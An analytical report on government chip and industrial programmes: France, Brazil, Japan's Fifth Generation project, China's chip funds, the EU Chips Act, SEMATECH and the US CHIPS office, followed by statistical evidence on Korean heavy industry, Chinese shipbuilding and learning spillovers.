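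Fuchi's project most likely failed because it committed early to one technical approach in a field that was changing fast. The VLSI project also committed early, but it was trying to catch up with IBM, and its members already had customers for better chips. Fuchi's team had nothing similar to guide it, because nobody had yet built a reasoning computer that people wanted to buy.

This comparison counts against theories that credit Japan's success to the quality of its officials, because the same ministry used similar methods twice within a few years, with very different results. Skilled officials may still have been necessary, but they could not predict in 1982 what computing would look like in 1992. The project failed as industrial policy, but it trained many young researchers in parallel computing, some of whom went on to university posts, and was perhaps reasonable value as basic research.

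### China's chip funds

China's national chip fund, or Big Fund, began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). The government and state-owned investors set up a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The funds buy shares in chip companies. Chinese plans from the first fund's early years set targets for domestic production to meet 40 percent of the country's chip demand by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that domestic production met about 16 percent of demand in 2020, with Chinese-owned companies meeting 6 percent.

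The funds had serious problems with corruption. In 2022 Chinese investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and several executives from the firm that managed its investments. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that had defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and related crimes.

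Chinese local governments also wasted money on chip projects of their own. In Wuhan, a district government backed HSMC, a company that announced a chip factory worth 128 billion yuan and hired a former TSMC executive to run the project. HSMC collapsed without making a commercial chip. Nobody outside China can calculate the total waste. Goldberg and colleagues note that much of China's financial support for the industry comes from local governments, and that the available estimates do not break it down by company or year.

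Yet China's capacity grew a great deal. Its share of world chip capacity rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 18 percent in 2020, according to industry figures that the European Court of Auditors reproduce in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), and the forecast for 2030 is 22 percent. Foreign-owned plants in China account for part of this. Much of the growth is in cheap chips made with older technology, as heise online's *European chip production* points out, but some Chinese companies have gone further. SMIC, a manufacturer in which the Big Fund invested, was making chips of the 7-nanometre class for Huawei phones by 2023. (Smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes, though they no longer measure any real part of the chip.)

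In 2026, China is strong in older chips but still weak in leading-edge ones, mainly because it cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML was still the only supplier in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), and export controls prevent it from selling these machines to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can reach about 7 nanometres with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step adds cost and chances for error. The Commission describes ASML's dominance as increasingly under threat and cites a Reuters report on China's effort to build rival machines.

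Corruption and restricted access to foreign technology are both plausible causes of the missed targets. Restricted access probably explains more of the gap at the leading edge, since even an honest fund could not have bought ASML's best machines. Corruption and careless local spending better explain why the gains cost so much. The programme failed by its own self-sufficiency targets, but it has partly succeeded if the aim was to build companies that could keep producing under export controls.

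### The European Union's 20 percent target

In 2021 the European Commission set a target that by 2030 the EU would make 20 percent, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips. This became the main objective of the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The plan called for €43 billion of policy-driven investment and a similar amount from private companies. The money was supposed to pay for shared pilot production lines and, above all, for new factories subsidised by national governments.

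The auditors found a basic mistake in the target. It defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres, but the Commission's starting figure of 10 percent was the European share of revenue across the whole chip supply chain. In 2020 only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, were making chips even at 5 nanometres. Europe's true starting point was therefore zero. (Intel disputes another detail in the audit, that the EU could make nothing smaller than 22 nanometres at the time, and says its Irish plant was making 14-nanometre chips in 2014. That does not rescue the starting figure.)

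Responsibility was even less clear. The Commission controlled about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion, or 5 percent. It approved national subsidies but had no mandate to coordinate them. Member states had to submit roadmaps for the EU's digital targets, but none of those the auditors examined mentioned a national contribution to the 20 percent target. National officials told the auditors that the Commission had never made clear how to turn it into national targets. Neither the companies that received subsidies nor the governments that paid them had to report their progress to the Commission. The Commission's 2026 evaluation of the Act describes the final impacts as "largely beyond the direct control of the Commission". The target was close to a symbolic commitment, even though much of the money was real, because the Commission had announced it without the authority or information to meet it.

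The target also did not match what European customers were buying. In a 2022 survey of 43 respondents, demand was concentrated in chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, which car makers and other industrial firms use. Of the 13 innovative factories that the auditors identified as approved or planned, only two would have made cutting-edge chips, and the company behind both had put them on hold. Intel later scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Science|Business reports. The eleven projects that the Commission had approved by the end of 2025 were worth only slightly more in total, at €31.6 billion.

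At the time of the audit, the Commission expected Europe to have 11.7 percent of supply-chain revenue in 2030. Its June 2026 forecast is 11.6 percent, slightly below the 2023 level. For chips alone, it expects a fall from 10.1 to 9.6 percent. Europe's manufacturing capacity should grow by 30 percent between 2023 and 2030, but the rest of the world is building too, so Europe would have only 8.1 percent of the total. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026) cites a higher growth estimate of 38 percent, but also puts the share at about 8 percent. None of these figures measures cutting-edge production, the subject of the target.

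Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official, argues that the Act at least maintained Europe's share while the world market doubled. A 2022 estimate by ASML partly supports him. The company calculated that keeping an 8 percent share of production would take about €63 billion by 2030, and reaching 20 percent about €251 billion. ASML sells chipmaking machines and benefits from higher spending, so its figures may be too high. But if they are roughly right, Europe announced enough money to keep its share while promising to more than double it.

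Most of the factories have yet to start production, so it is too early to judge them. The Act has also produced five pilot lines and a network of centres that help smaller firms use them. Lotito stresses that these are outputs, and that two years is too short to tell whether they will lead to commercial production. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposed replacement, would do more to encourage demand for European chips and still refers to the 2030 target.

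### Which causes hold up

| | Goal | Main instrument | Spending | Result | Most likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1966–75 | An independent computer maker | A favoured national company | Several hundred million francs in the first five years | Merger with a partly American company; a lasting research institute | Sheltered sales and a contest with IBM |
| Brazil, 1977–92 | Technological autonomy | A ban on foreign competitors | Cost buyers $716 million in 1984–88 | Expensive, outdated computers | Captive customers and costly parts |
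| Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason | A shared laboratory | Over ¥50 billion | Prototypes and trained researchers, but no industry | An early bet on one technology |
| China, since 2014 | 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025 | State investment funds | About 687 billion yuan raised | Missed targets, but much more capacity | Limited access to foreign machines; corruption added to the cost |
| EU, since 2021 | 20 percent of cutting-edge chips by 2030 | National subsidies and pilot lines | €86 billion announced | More capacity, but a flat share | A target nobody had the power to meet |

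Formal performance conditions may matter less than having customers who can refuse to buy. The lack of such conditions may help explain Brazil's failure, since its firms kept their protection whether or not they improved. But Japan's VLSI project had no export condition either. The Japanese companies did have to sell chips abroad, and from 1974 they faced imports at home. Brazil's large buyers could not buy elsewhere, and CII relied on public bodies that were under pressure to buy from it. South Korea had both formal conditions and customers who could refuse.

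A small home market only partly explains these failures, and it does the most damage when policy also confines firms to it. Brazil's whole microcomputer industry made only about 183,000 machines in 1986, a good year, and ten producers supplied about 80 percent of legal sales, so none of them had much room to cut costs through volume. South Korea and Taiwan had smaller economies than Brazil but got around the problem by exporting.

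All the successful programmes bet on a fixed technical goal. Taiwan chose watch chips, and South Korea chose a four-million-bit memory chip. Other companies were already selling these products or racing to develop them, and the programmes lasted three or four years. But the Fifth Generation team had to guess what would be useful a decade later. It was not selling anything, so it had less chance to learn from the market that it had guessed wrong.

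Thinly spread money is a weak explanation on its own. In 2023 the European Commission approved €8.1 billion of national aid for 68 chip projects in 14 countries, an average of about €120 million each, while a new chip factory costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang. But many were research projects that did not need a whole factory. South Korea also split a programme worth less than $100 million among three rival companies, but each already had factories and managers who wanted to make the product. China raised far more money and still wasted a good deal of it.

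The cause of failure that best distinguishes the EU from the successful countries is that no one was responsible for meeting its target. Tarui ran the VLSI research, ITRI had to get a factory working, and each Korean company had technical goals that affected its later funding. South Korea managed this without putting one ministry in charge of coordination, so responsibility does not require a single powerful agency. But it is not enough for success, since the Fifth Generation project failed even though Fuchi was clearly in charge of it.

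## How quickly can a government build technical expertise? Evidence from United States chip programmes

The United States had no counterpart to Japan's MITI or Taiwan's ITRI. Its military and space programmes bought about half of the integrated circuits that American companies made in the early 1960s, as Bown and Wang recount, but these orders mattered less as private demand grew. The government twice had to quickly find people who understood chipmaking. In 1987 it helped pay for a consortium staffed largely with engineers on loan from companies, and in 2022 it hired its own team.

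### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturing. The Defense Department, worried about relying on foreign chips, contributed up to $100 million a year, just under half the budget. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Some smaller companies said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers.

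SEMATECH had about 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, of whom about 220 were on loan from member companies for six to thirty months. Japan's VLSI project had also borrowed its researchers. Borrowing staff is a quick way to assemble experts, and they take what they learn back to their employers, but it probably does little to build the government's own expertise.

SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips. At first it worked on how to make them, and aimed to shrink circuit lines from 0.8 to 0.25 micrometres. It bought equipment, experimented with it and passed the results to members. From about 1990 it spent more of its money helping American equipment makers develop better machines. These projects received under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining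 that SEMATECH had strayed from its original purpose.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or just saved them from repeating each other's work. The answer affects the case for public money, because companies may need a subsidy to do research that helps their rivals as much as themselves, but they have good reason to share costs without one.

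In a simplified version of their model, the research that benefits a member is

E = R + θB,

where R is the member's own research spending, B is SEMATECH's whole budget, and θ is how much a dollar of that budget is worth to the member compared with a dollar of its own research. A company that wants to keep E the same can cut R by θB. If SEMATECH mainly helped companies share work, its members' research spending should therefore have fallen.

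Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the fourteen members. They allowed for each company's age and usual research spending, and for the industry's ups and downs. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They took 1.4 percent as a typical figure and applied it to the members' 1991 sales:

0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million.

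This is roughly $300 million a year, or about 9 percent of the industry's research spending. On this reading, SEMATECH made research more efficient, but its members would have had good reason to pay for it themselves.

*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls this effect small and marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since the main estimates are roughly three to four times their standard errors. A better reason for caution is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data do not capture. The earlier study also cannot show whether SEMATECH changed what non-members spent.

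SEMATECH's contribution to the American industry's recovery is even harder to determine. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. But the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, probably too soon for new research to be the cause. The dollar had also fallen, a 1986 trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these factors may explain most of the recovery. SEMATECH probably helped its members, but there is little evidence that it rescued the industry.

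### Hiring a team from scratch

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The department ran the programme through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses America's AI testing centre. Mike Schmidt, the first employee of the new CHIPS Program Office, started in September. He had "no people, no processes, no strategy", he recalls in *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, a Statecraft interview with three of the office's founders.

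He did have money, as the office could spend 2 percent of the factory funds, or $780 million, on administration, and expected this to last 20 to 30 years. Sara Meyers, the office's chief operating officer, stresses in the Roosevelt Institute's *Staff Up Quickly and Competently* that such percentages only work for large programmes. A smaller Commerce programme for regional technology hubs could spend 3 percent on administration, but that came to just $13.8 million. At $250,000 per person per year, this would pay for 11 people for five years, with nothing left for other administrative costs.

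The office also had unusual freedom in hiring. The CHIPS Act let the department appoint up to 25 specialists on special pay. NIST's *Chief Risk Officer, CHIPS Program Office*, a job advertisement, offered $220,000 to $292,300 on special pay, compared with $169,279 to $197,200 on the ordinary scale. For most other posts, managers could use exemptions to skip much of the normal competitive process. Meyers says hiring took 67 days on average, while the federal average was 101 days in 2024.

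About 30 people on loan from elsewhere in the department helped at the start. The office had about 100 staff by June 2023, 139 by January 2024 and about 180 at its peak. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, helped to recruit people. Some staff came from Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and other investment firms, and some had decades of experience at chip companies. Todd Fisher, who led the investment team, had worked at the private equity firm KKR. The recruits from finance and industry worked with career civil servants who knew how to get things done in government.

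Hiring from industry could easily have led to conflicts of interest, so the office vetted candidates before offering them jobs and made them sell broad categories of shares. In Evans's terms, the recruits' experience made the office embedded, and these rules helped keep it autonomous.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) found that the factory and research offices had hired 149 people by September 2023, against a goal of 135, but criticised them for lacking a comprehensive workforce plan. Officials replied that they had been too busy hiring to write one, and Meyers called the criticism absurd. Her objection has some merit, since the office had hired good people ahead of schedule. But a written record of the skills it needed might have helped whoever had to rebuild the team later.

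### From law to signed contracts

| Stage | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Law | August 2022 | Congress provided the money |
| Rules for applicants | By February 2023 | Three months of drafting, then three of talks with other agencies |
| Applications | To autumn 2023 | Intel's last application arrived in September |
| Preliminary terms | From late 2023 | Intel received a draft in November and agreed terms in March 2024 |
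| Final contracts | From September 2024 | 40 factory projects had awards by January 2025 |

The CHIPS office set minimum standards in six categories and then used its judgement, giving most weight to economic and national security. Many grant programmes instead score applications by points and fund the highest totals. CHIPS staff talked to companies throughout and pushed them to build more, or to bring newer technology to the United States.

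The office set the size of each award by estimating how much money the project needed to reach the company's required rate of return. The makers of the most advanced chips together asked for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. Federal awards usually covered 5 to 15 percent of a project's cost. Companies received the money as they met agreed milestones, which are a form of performance condition. The office began with two small deals, worth $35 million and $162 million, and used them to work out its methods before finishing the large ones.

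Preliminary terms settled the amount and timing of payments. The final contracts also had to settle who would bear the risk if something went wrong. Companies strongly disliked the government's first drafts and wanted to know who would be running the office in ten years. Schmidt and Fisher spent days on these details at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan. When Schmidt asked how the contract compared with Japan's, TSMC's lawyer said the company had no contract with Japan and just submitted evidence of its investment. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt advises any future team to drop 25 to 50 percent of such provisions at the start.

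Critics blamed the delays on social requirements instead. Companies seeking large awards had to submit childcare plans, for example, and Republican senators objected to rules about recruiting women and minorities. Schmidt says he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes on childcare. He had more trouble with a 1931 law on construction wages, because another department enforced it. Under that law, a company that had already started building a factory might have to check the past pay of 20,000 workers who had since left the site.

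Schmidt has an interest in defending his programme. But American Compass, a conservative think tank that supported the Act, also thought critics had exaggerated the effect of the social requirements. It was more worried that the requirements would make Republicans less likely to support future programmes. It acknowledged delays, and noted that TSMC and Intel had cited uncertain or slow federal funding when they postponed factories.

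The office made its first final award in September 2024, just over two years after the law passed, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It had taken about a year to hire most of the team and another year to produce the first contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans that the department had committed to 19 companies by January 2025. The office's former leaders put the awards at $34 billion.

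### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The office lost much of its staff within weeks of the change of administration. Of about 140 employees, 20 accepted offers to resign and the government fired another 40 in early March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which cites Reuters. But one fired employee said in Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) that two-thirds of CHIPS staff had lost their jobs.

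Those 40 people were still on probation, which lasts two years for staff hired under some of the exemptions. Meyers points out that the rules that helped the office hire quickly also made its staff easy to fire. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the office's leaders had urged the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to keep the fired staff, who tracked whether companies were meeting their milestones.

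Most of the original team has left, though many had always planned to return to the private sector. The Trump administration kept the office, moved it into the new United States Investment Accelerator and hired more people. Schmidt thinks many of the new hires are "pretty good".

The government's treatment of companies changed more sharply. In August 2025 it released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, and took about 10 percent of the company's shares in return. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, citing court documents).

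An Intel shareholder is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, with a hearing due on 10 December 2026. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. But a government that pays at once can no longer withhold money if a factory is late.

Supporters of such deals say that taxpayers should share in the profits. Taylor-Kale (2026), a senior defence official under President Biden, accepts in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that public stakes could be useful, but doubts that the CHIPS Act allows the government to demand shares in return for grants. Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that Todd Young, the Republican senator who drafted the foundation of the Act, also said Congress never intended it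 to be used this way. The practice has nevertheless spread. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) found that the Commerce Department now considers whether a company will offer equity when it sets awards, and that it has amended the existing awards of 14 companies.

The research programme fared worst. The department cancelled awards representing $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, including the award for the legally required National Semiconductor Technology Center, citing the need to match the administration's priorities. Legis1, summarising GAO's findings, says the cancellations conflict with the law and that GAO found the plan to re-establish the centre too vague. The department also disbanded an advisory committee that Congress had required. A former official told the American Institute of Physics that "almost everyone" who had overseen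 the centre at the department left in 2025.

The factories have done better. In its first count, reported by MeriTalk, GAO found that one of the 40 projects was complete and others were progressing. By August 2026 the programme had grown to 49 projects at 24 companies. TSMC is now making some of Nvidia's advanced AI chips in Arizona, and Fisher expects the United States to make 20 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2022.

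The office probably deserves only part of the credit. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the Act. The Act also created a separate tax credit of 25 percent of a company's investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Even at the original rate, the credit was worth more than a typical award, and it does not require a team of negotiators. Schmidt argues that the AI boom, which nobody had planned for, made new factories inevitable somewhere, and that the Act helped bring them to the United States. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many would have come with the tax credit alone. The best case for the office is that it secured commitments that a tax credit could not, such as to build additional factories and to package advanced chips in the United States.

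### Law, money and people

Law protected the factory programme better than the research. Companies had signed contracts and were already spending their own money, so they had strong reasons to defend their awards, although 14 of them later accepted changes. The research centre also had a legal mandate, but the department cancelled its award anyway. GAO can report the conflict and recommend a plan, but it cannot make the department carry it out.

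SEMATECH relied on annual contributions from the Defense Department, which Congress first approved for five years and then renewed in 1993. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop taking this money after 1997. It could do without the money because its members already paid half the budget and employed most of its technical staff. The CHIPS office had no members to share its costs and supply staff, but Congress had provided its money up front, which made it possible to hire experts quickly. A lack of funds therefore does not explain why the office lost staff in 2025, and secure funding was not enough to keep them.

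Much of the office's independence also depended on the people in charge. Schmidt recalls a company that had a separate matter before the department's export control bureau. The office could have used this to get a larger investment, but its general counsel said, "We don't do that." Schmidt says the office's protections against political interference were norms and procedures that Congress had not written into law. The next administration was free to take a different approach with Intel.

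Fisher was never sure that anyone could repeat what the office did. Near the end he told Schmidt that he expected to finish the deals, but that "nothing about it seems repeatable or sustainable". Meyers is more hopeful, and wants Congress to give every major industrial programme similar hiring powers and enough money for administration. That would help the next team start quickly, but a new government could also quickly dismiss the team's recent recruits unless Congress changes the probation rules.

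## What do statistical studies show about why industrial policy works?

Histories of chip programmes cannot show what would have happened without the programmes. Governments choose which industries to support, so an industry that grows after getting help might have grown anyway, and one that shrinks might have shrunk faster without it. Economists call this the identification problem, and it is why nobody can say how much of Japan's success came from the VLSI project, or how many new American factories the CHIPS Act caused.

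Credible statistical evidence on industrial policy barely existed until the past few years, according to Juhász and colleagues. The newer studies are generally more favourable to industrial policy than the older ones. But most of them measure what happened to an industry, and few measure the quality of the government that helped it.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The older studies mostly asked whether industries with more support performed better, and usually found that they performed worse. Juhász and colleagues use a small model to explain why this result is so hard to interpret. In their model, an industry grows at the rate

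g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

Here A is how fast the industry would grow if its market worked perfectly, θ is how badly the market fails (from 0 to 1), and s is the subsidy. The last term is the cost of running the subsidy. It rises more and more steeply as the subsidy grows, and φ is higher for less capable governments.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose A and φ are both 10 and α(s) is s²/2. A government that cares only about growth will set s equal to θ. An industry with a mild market failure (θ = 0.2) gets a small subsidy and grows by 8.2 percent a year instead of 8. One with a severe failure (θ = 0.6) gets a large subsidy and grows by 5.8 percent instead of 4. The subsidies helped both industries, but the one with the larger subsidy still grew more slowly. A corrupt government that paid its friends in bad industries would produce the same pattern, so a researcher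 cannot tell from the pattern alone which kind of government gave the subsidies.

The best-known negative result comes from Japan. Richard Beason and David Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996) examined cheap government loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief across 13 broad sectors from 1955 to 1990. It found that a disproportionate amount of support went to slow-growing sectors, and it found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

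Japanese policy may have failed, but a sensible policy could have produced the same figures. Juhász and colleagues point out that Japan also spent heavily to help declining industries, which would make support look bad in any such comparison. Beason and Weinstein's findings still count against the popular view that officials mostly backed future winners. But they are weak evidence about chip policy, because data on only 13 sectors can't separate the VLSI project from the rest of electrical manufacturing.

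Researchers can get around the problem when some producers get help by accident. For example, Napoleon's blockade of British trade shielded some French regions more than others from British cotton yarn between 1806 and 1813. Juhász found that the better-shielded regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after the blockade ended. Hanlon found that North American shipyards with more protection from British competition switched from wooden to metal ships, but found little sign that they became competitive abroad.

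Accidents like these can show that temporary protection sometimes works, but not that officials would protect the right industries, because no official chose which ones to protect. A sceptic can accept the French result and still expect lobbyists to decide who gets help in practice. Likewise, if the result had been negative, a supporter of industrial policy could have replied that nobody proposes to protect industries at random.

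### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies a policy that officials chose for reasons that had little to do with lobbying. In 1969 President Nixon said that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, and in January 1973 its government began building up the industries that could supply one: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It did this mainly through loans at interest rates about 5 percentage points below ordinary ones. The government dismantled the policy after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979.

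Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing, before and after the drive began:

effect = change in targeted industries − change in other industries.

Anything that affected all manufacturers equally, such as a world recession, cancels out. The method works if both groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. Lane digitised industrial surveys to build two datasets, a detailed one for 1970–86 and a coarser one for 1967–86. The table gives his preferred estimates from the detailed data, averaged over the years after 1972.

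| | Targeted industries relative to others |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Materials and other bought-in inputs | +109% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Value added per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |

Most of the extra output came from extra workers, machines and materials. The evidence that companies also became more efficient is weaker. Plant records start only after the drive. In 1980–86, the targeted plants were 0 to 6 percent more productive than others, depending on the method. The estimated effect on output is also smaller in the coarser data, at about 77 percent.

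Exports took longer to respond. Targeted products became 10.6 percentage points more likely to reach comparative advantage, meaning they made up a larger share of South Korea's exports than of the world's. This effect kept growing after the policy ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of it. Industries that bought a lot from the targeted industries also grew faster, but the targeted industries' suppliers benefited little.

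There are good reasons to believe the policy caused much of this. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973, and neither output nor investment fell in the other industries. Foreign lenders had also expected the targeted industries to fail. In 1969 the World Bank blocked a proposed steel mill because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Lane found similar results when he compared South Korea's industries with the same industries abroad.

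Still, the detailed data cover only three years before the drive, and planners picked industries in which Japan had already succeeded. Some of those industries may have been about to grow quickly anyway.

The study does not count the drive's costs, so it cannot show that the country gained overall. Juhász and colleagues cite two later studies of the same drive, one that found large long-run gains in welfare and another that made a plausible case that the policy sent resources to the wrong places. Juhász and colleagues themselves think the drive was "almost certainly exceptionally effective". Contrary to Lane's result, a study of steel policies across many countries found that in developing countries they hurt exports by the industries that use steel.

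Lane suggests that success probably depends on capable officials and on political leaders who want the policy to work. His method cannot test this, because the same government ran policy for both groups of industries.

### China's shipyards

China's shipbuilding programme expanded the industry at a very high cost. In 2000 China built less than 10 percent of the world's ships. The government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its 2006–10 plan, and within a few years China was the largest producer.

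China did not publish what it spent on supporting its shipyards, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated this from how shipyards behaved between 1998 and 2014. They modelled how companies decide whether to enter the industry, how much to build and invest, and when to leave. They then estimated how far costs fell once the policy began, using costs in other countries as a comparison where possible, and treated the unexplained fall as subsidy. The model also let them simulate the industry without the policy, or with only parts of it.

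China's subsidies to shipbuilding totaled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). About 69 percent helped new companies enter the industry, for example through cheap land. Another 25 percent lowered the cost of building ships, and 6 percent supported investment. From 2006 to 2013 the policy raised investment by 140 percent, entry by 120 percent and China's world market share by more than 40 percent. But 70 percent of the expansion was business taken from Japan and South Korea, and every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders.

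Entry subsidies lowered the return most. They attracted small, inefficient yards, many of which stood idle after ship prices collapsed in the financial crisis. Production and investment subsidies were more effective because larger, more efficient companies made more use of them. They brought in about 1.5 yuan of revenue for each yuan spent, which might satisfy a government that mainly wants market share. China spent most during the boom, when expansion was expensive. Spending during slumps would have been nearly twice as effective at raising profits.

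During the slump, the government stopped new companies from entering and gave priority for support to yards on a "White List". Returns improved once support became selective, but the list favoured state-owned companies over some of the most efficient ones.

Profit is a narrow measure of success. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though they do not estimate how much of that was a net gain. Naval shipbuilding may have benefited too. The subsidy figures depend on the model. If Chinese yards' costs fell after 2006 for some reason the model leaves out, the savings would be wrongly included in the subsidy estimate.

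Shipbuilding programmes have had mixed results elsewhere too. *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) found that some national programmes disappointed even when judged only by growth.

### When learning justifies a subsidy

The usual economic argument for subsidising chips is that companies learn by making them, as when the cost of memory chips fell by 20 percent with each doubling of total output. The general form of this learning curve is

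c(Q) = c₁Q^(−b),

where Q is the number of chips a company has made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first one and c(Q) is the cost now. A 20 percent fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. With a curve this steep, a newcomer may be hopelessly expensive today and competitive in a few years.

That alone does not justify a subsidy. A company that keeps all the benefits of its own learning has good reason to accept early losses as an investment. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that chips made in Taiwan would have cost about 9 percent more if producers there had ignored the future savings from producing more now. The government may still need to step in if banks will not finance several years of losses, but the reason would then be a lack of credit rather than the learning itself. Samsung did not need such help in the 1980s because its other businesses covered the losses.

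The argument is stronger when knowledge leaks to other companies. Engineers change jobs, and equipment makers take what they learn from one customer to the next. Suppose a chip sells for $10 and costs $12 to make. Making it saves the company $1 in future costs and saves ten rivals $0.20 each. The company counts only its own saving:

10 − 12 + 1 = −$1.

It will not make the chip. But the value to all the companies and their customers together is

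10 − 12 + 1 + (10 × 0.20) = +$1.

A subsidy of just over $1 would fix this. But if eight of the ten rivals are abroad, the leak is worth only $0.40 to the home country, which would lose $0.60 on every chip. Its government then has little economic reason to pay, even though the world would gain.

Irwin and Klenow measured these leaks in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using company data on seven generations of memory chips. They found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. In an industry of ten equal companies, a company would still learn about three times as much from its nine rivals' combined production as from its own.

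Two of their other findings weaken the case for national subsidies. Knowledge spread as easily between countries as within them, so foreign companies would share the benefits. Experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of the seven cases, so a subsidized lead might not last. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, which suggests they had some other advantage.

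Goldberg and colleagues studied newer kinds of chips, leaving out memory. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips reported what they had paid factories to make them. In the February 2026 version of their study, a producer's experience with a technology is

H = 1 + own output + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same technology,

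and cost falls in proportion to H^(−0.36). Doubling H therefore cuts cost by about 22 percent. When the researchers allowed a producer to learn only from its own output of the same technology, the estimate was just 4.5 percent. It rose to 12.4 percent when they added its other technologies, and to 22.3 percent when they added foreign production.

A producer learns about seven times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip made abroad. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many chips as the producer does, so foreign experience probably has the larger total effect. Countries that enter late benefit most from it.

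This result relies heavily on prices. China and other latecomers started out charging less than the leaders, Taiwan and Japan, and the model counts this as evidence that they had learned from the leaders. But the latecomers could also have been subsidising their first years of production, and the researchers cannot rule this out. The survey also records only each factory's country, so the model treats each country as a single producer. It therefore cannot measure how much companies in the same country learn from each other, which is the kind of learning that would best justify a national subsidy.

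The same model gives a rough estimate of production subsidies. After allowing for wages, quality and technology, costs were 4.3 to 6.8 percent lower in the other producing countries than in Taiwan, and Goldberg and colleagues interpret this gap as subsidy. China's figure, 6.3 percent, was slightly below those of Japan and South Korea. But cheap electricity or better management could also explain the gap, and the estimates do not show whether any country's subsidies were worth their cost.

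How much knowledge spreads between countries also depends on what companies and governments allow. If they cut a country off from foreign technology, as export controls have partly done to China, its subsidies would benefit its own industry more, but it would have to learn more of the technology by itself.

Knowledge spreads between firms to different degrees in other industries. Lane found signs of shared learning in South Korea's targeted industries, though he stresses that these are only correlations. Barwick and colleagues found no industry-wide learning in Chinese shipbuilding. An argument that holds for chips may therefore not apply to another industry, even one that also makes complicated products in expensive plants.

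### State capacity

Peter Evans, whose theory of embedded autonomy drew on South Korea, later tested part of it with James Rauch. In *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), they asked experts how the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries had hired and promoted officials between 1970 and 1990. A country scored higher if it recruited on merit and offered its officials long, rewarding careers. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even after accounting for their initial income and education levels.

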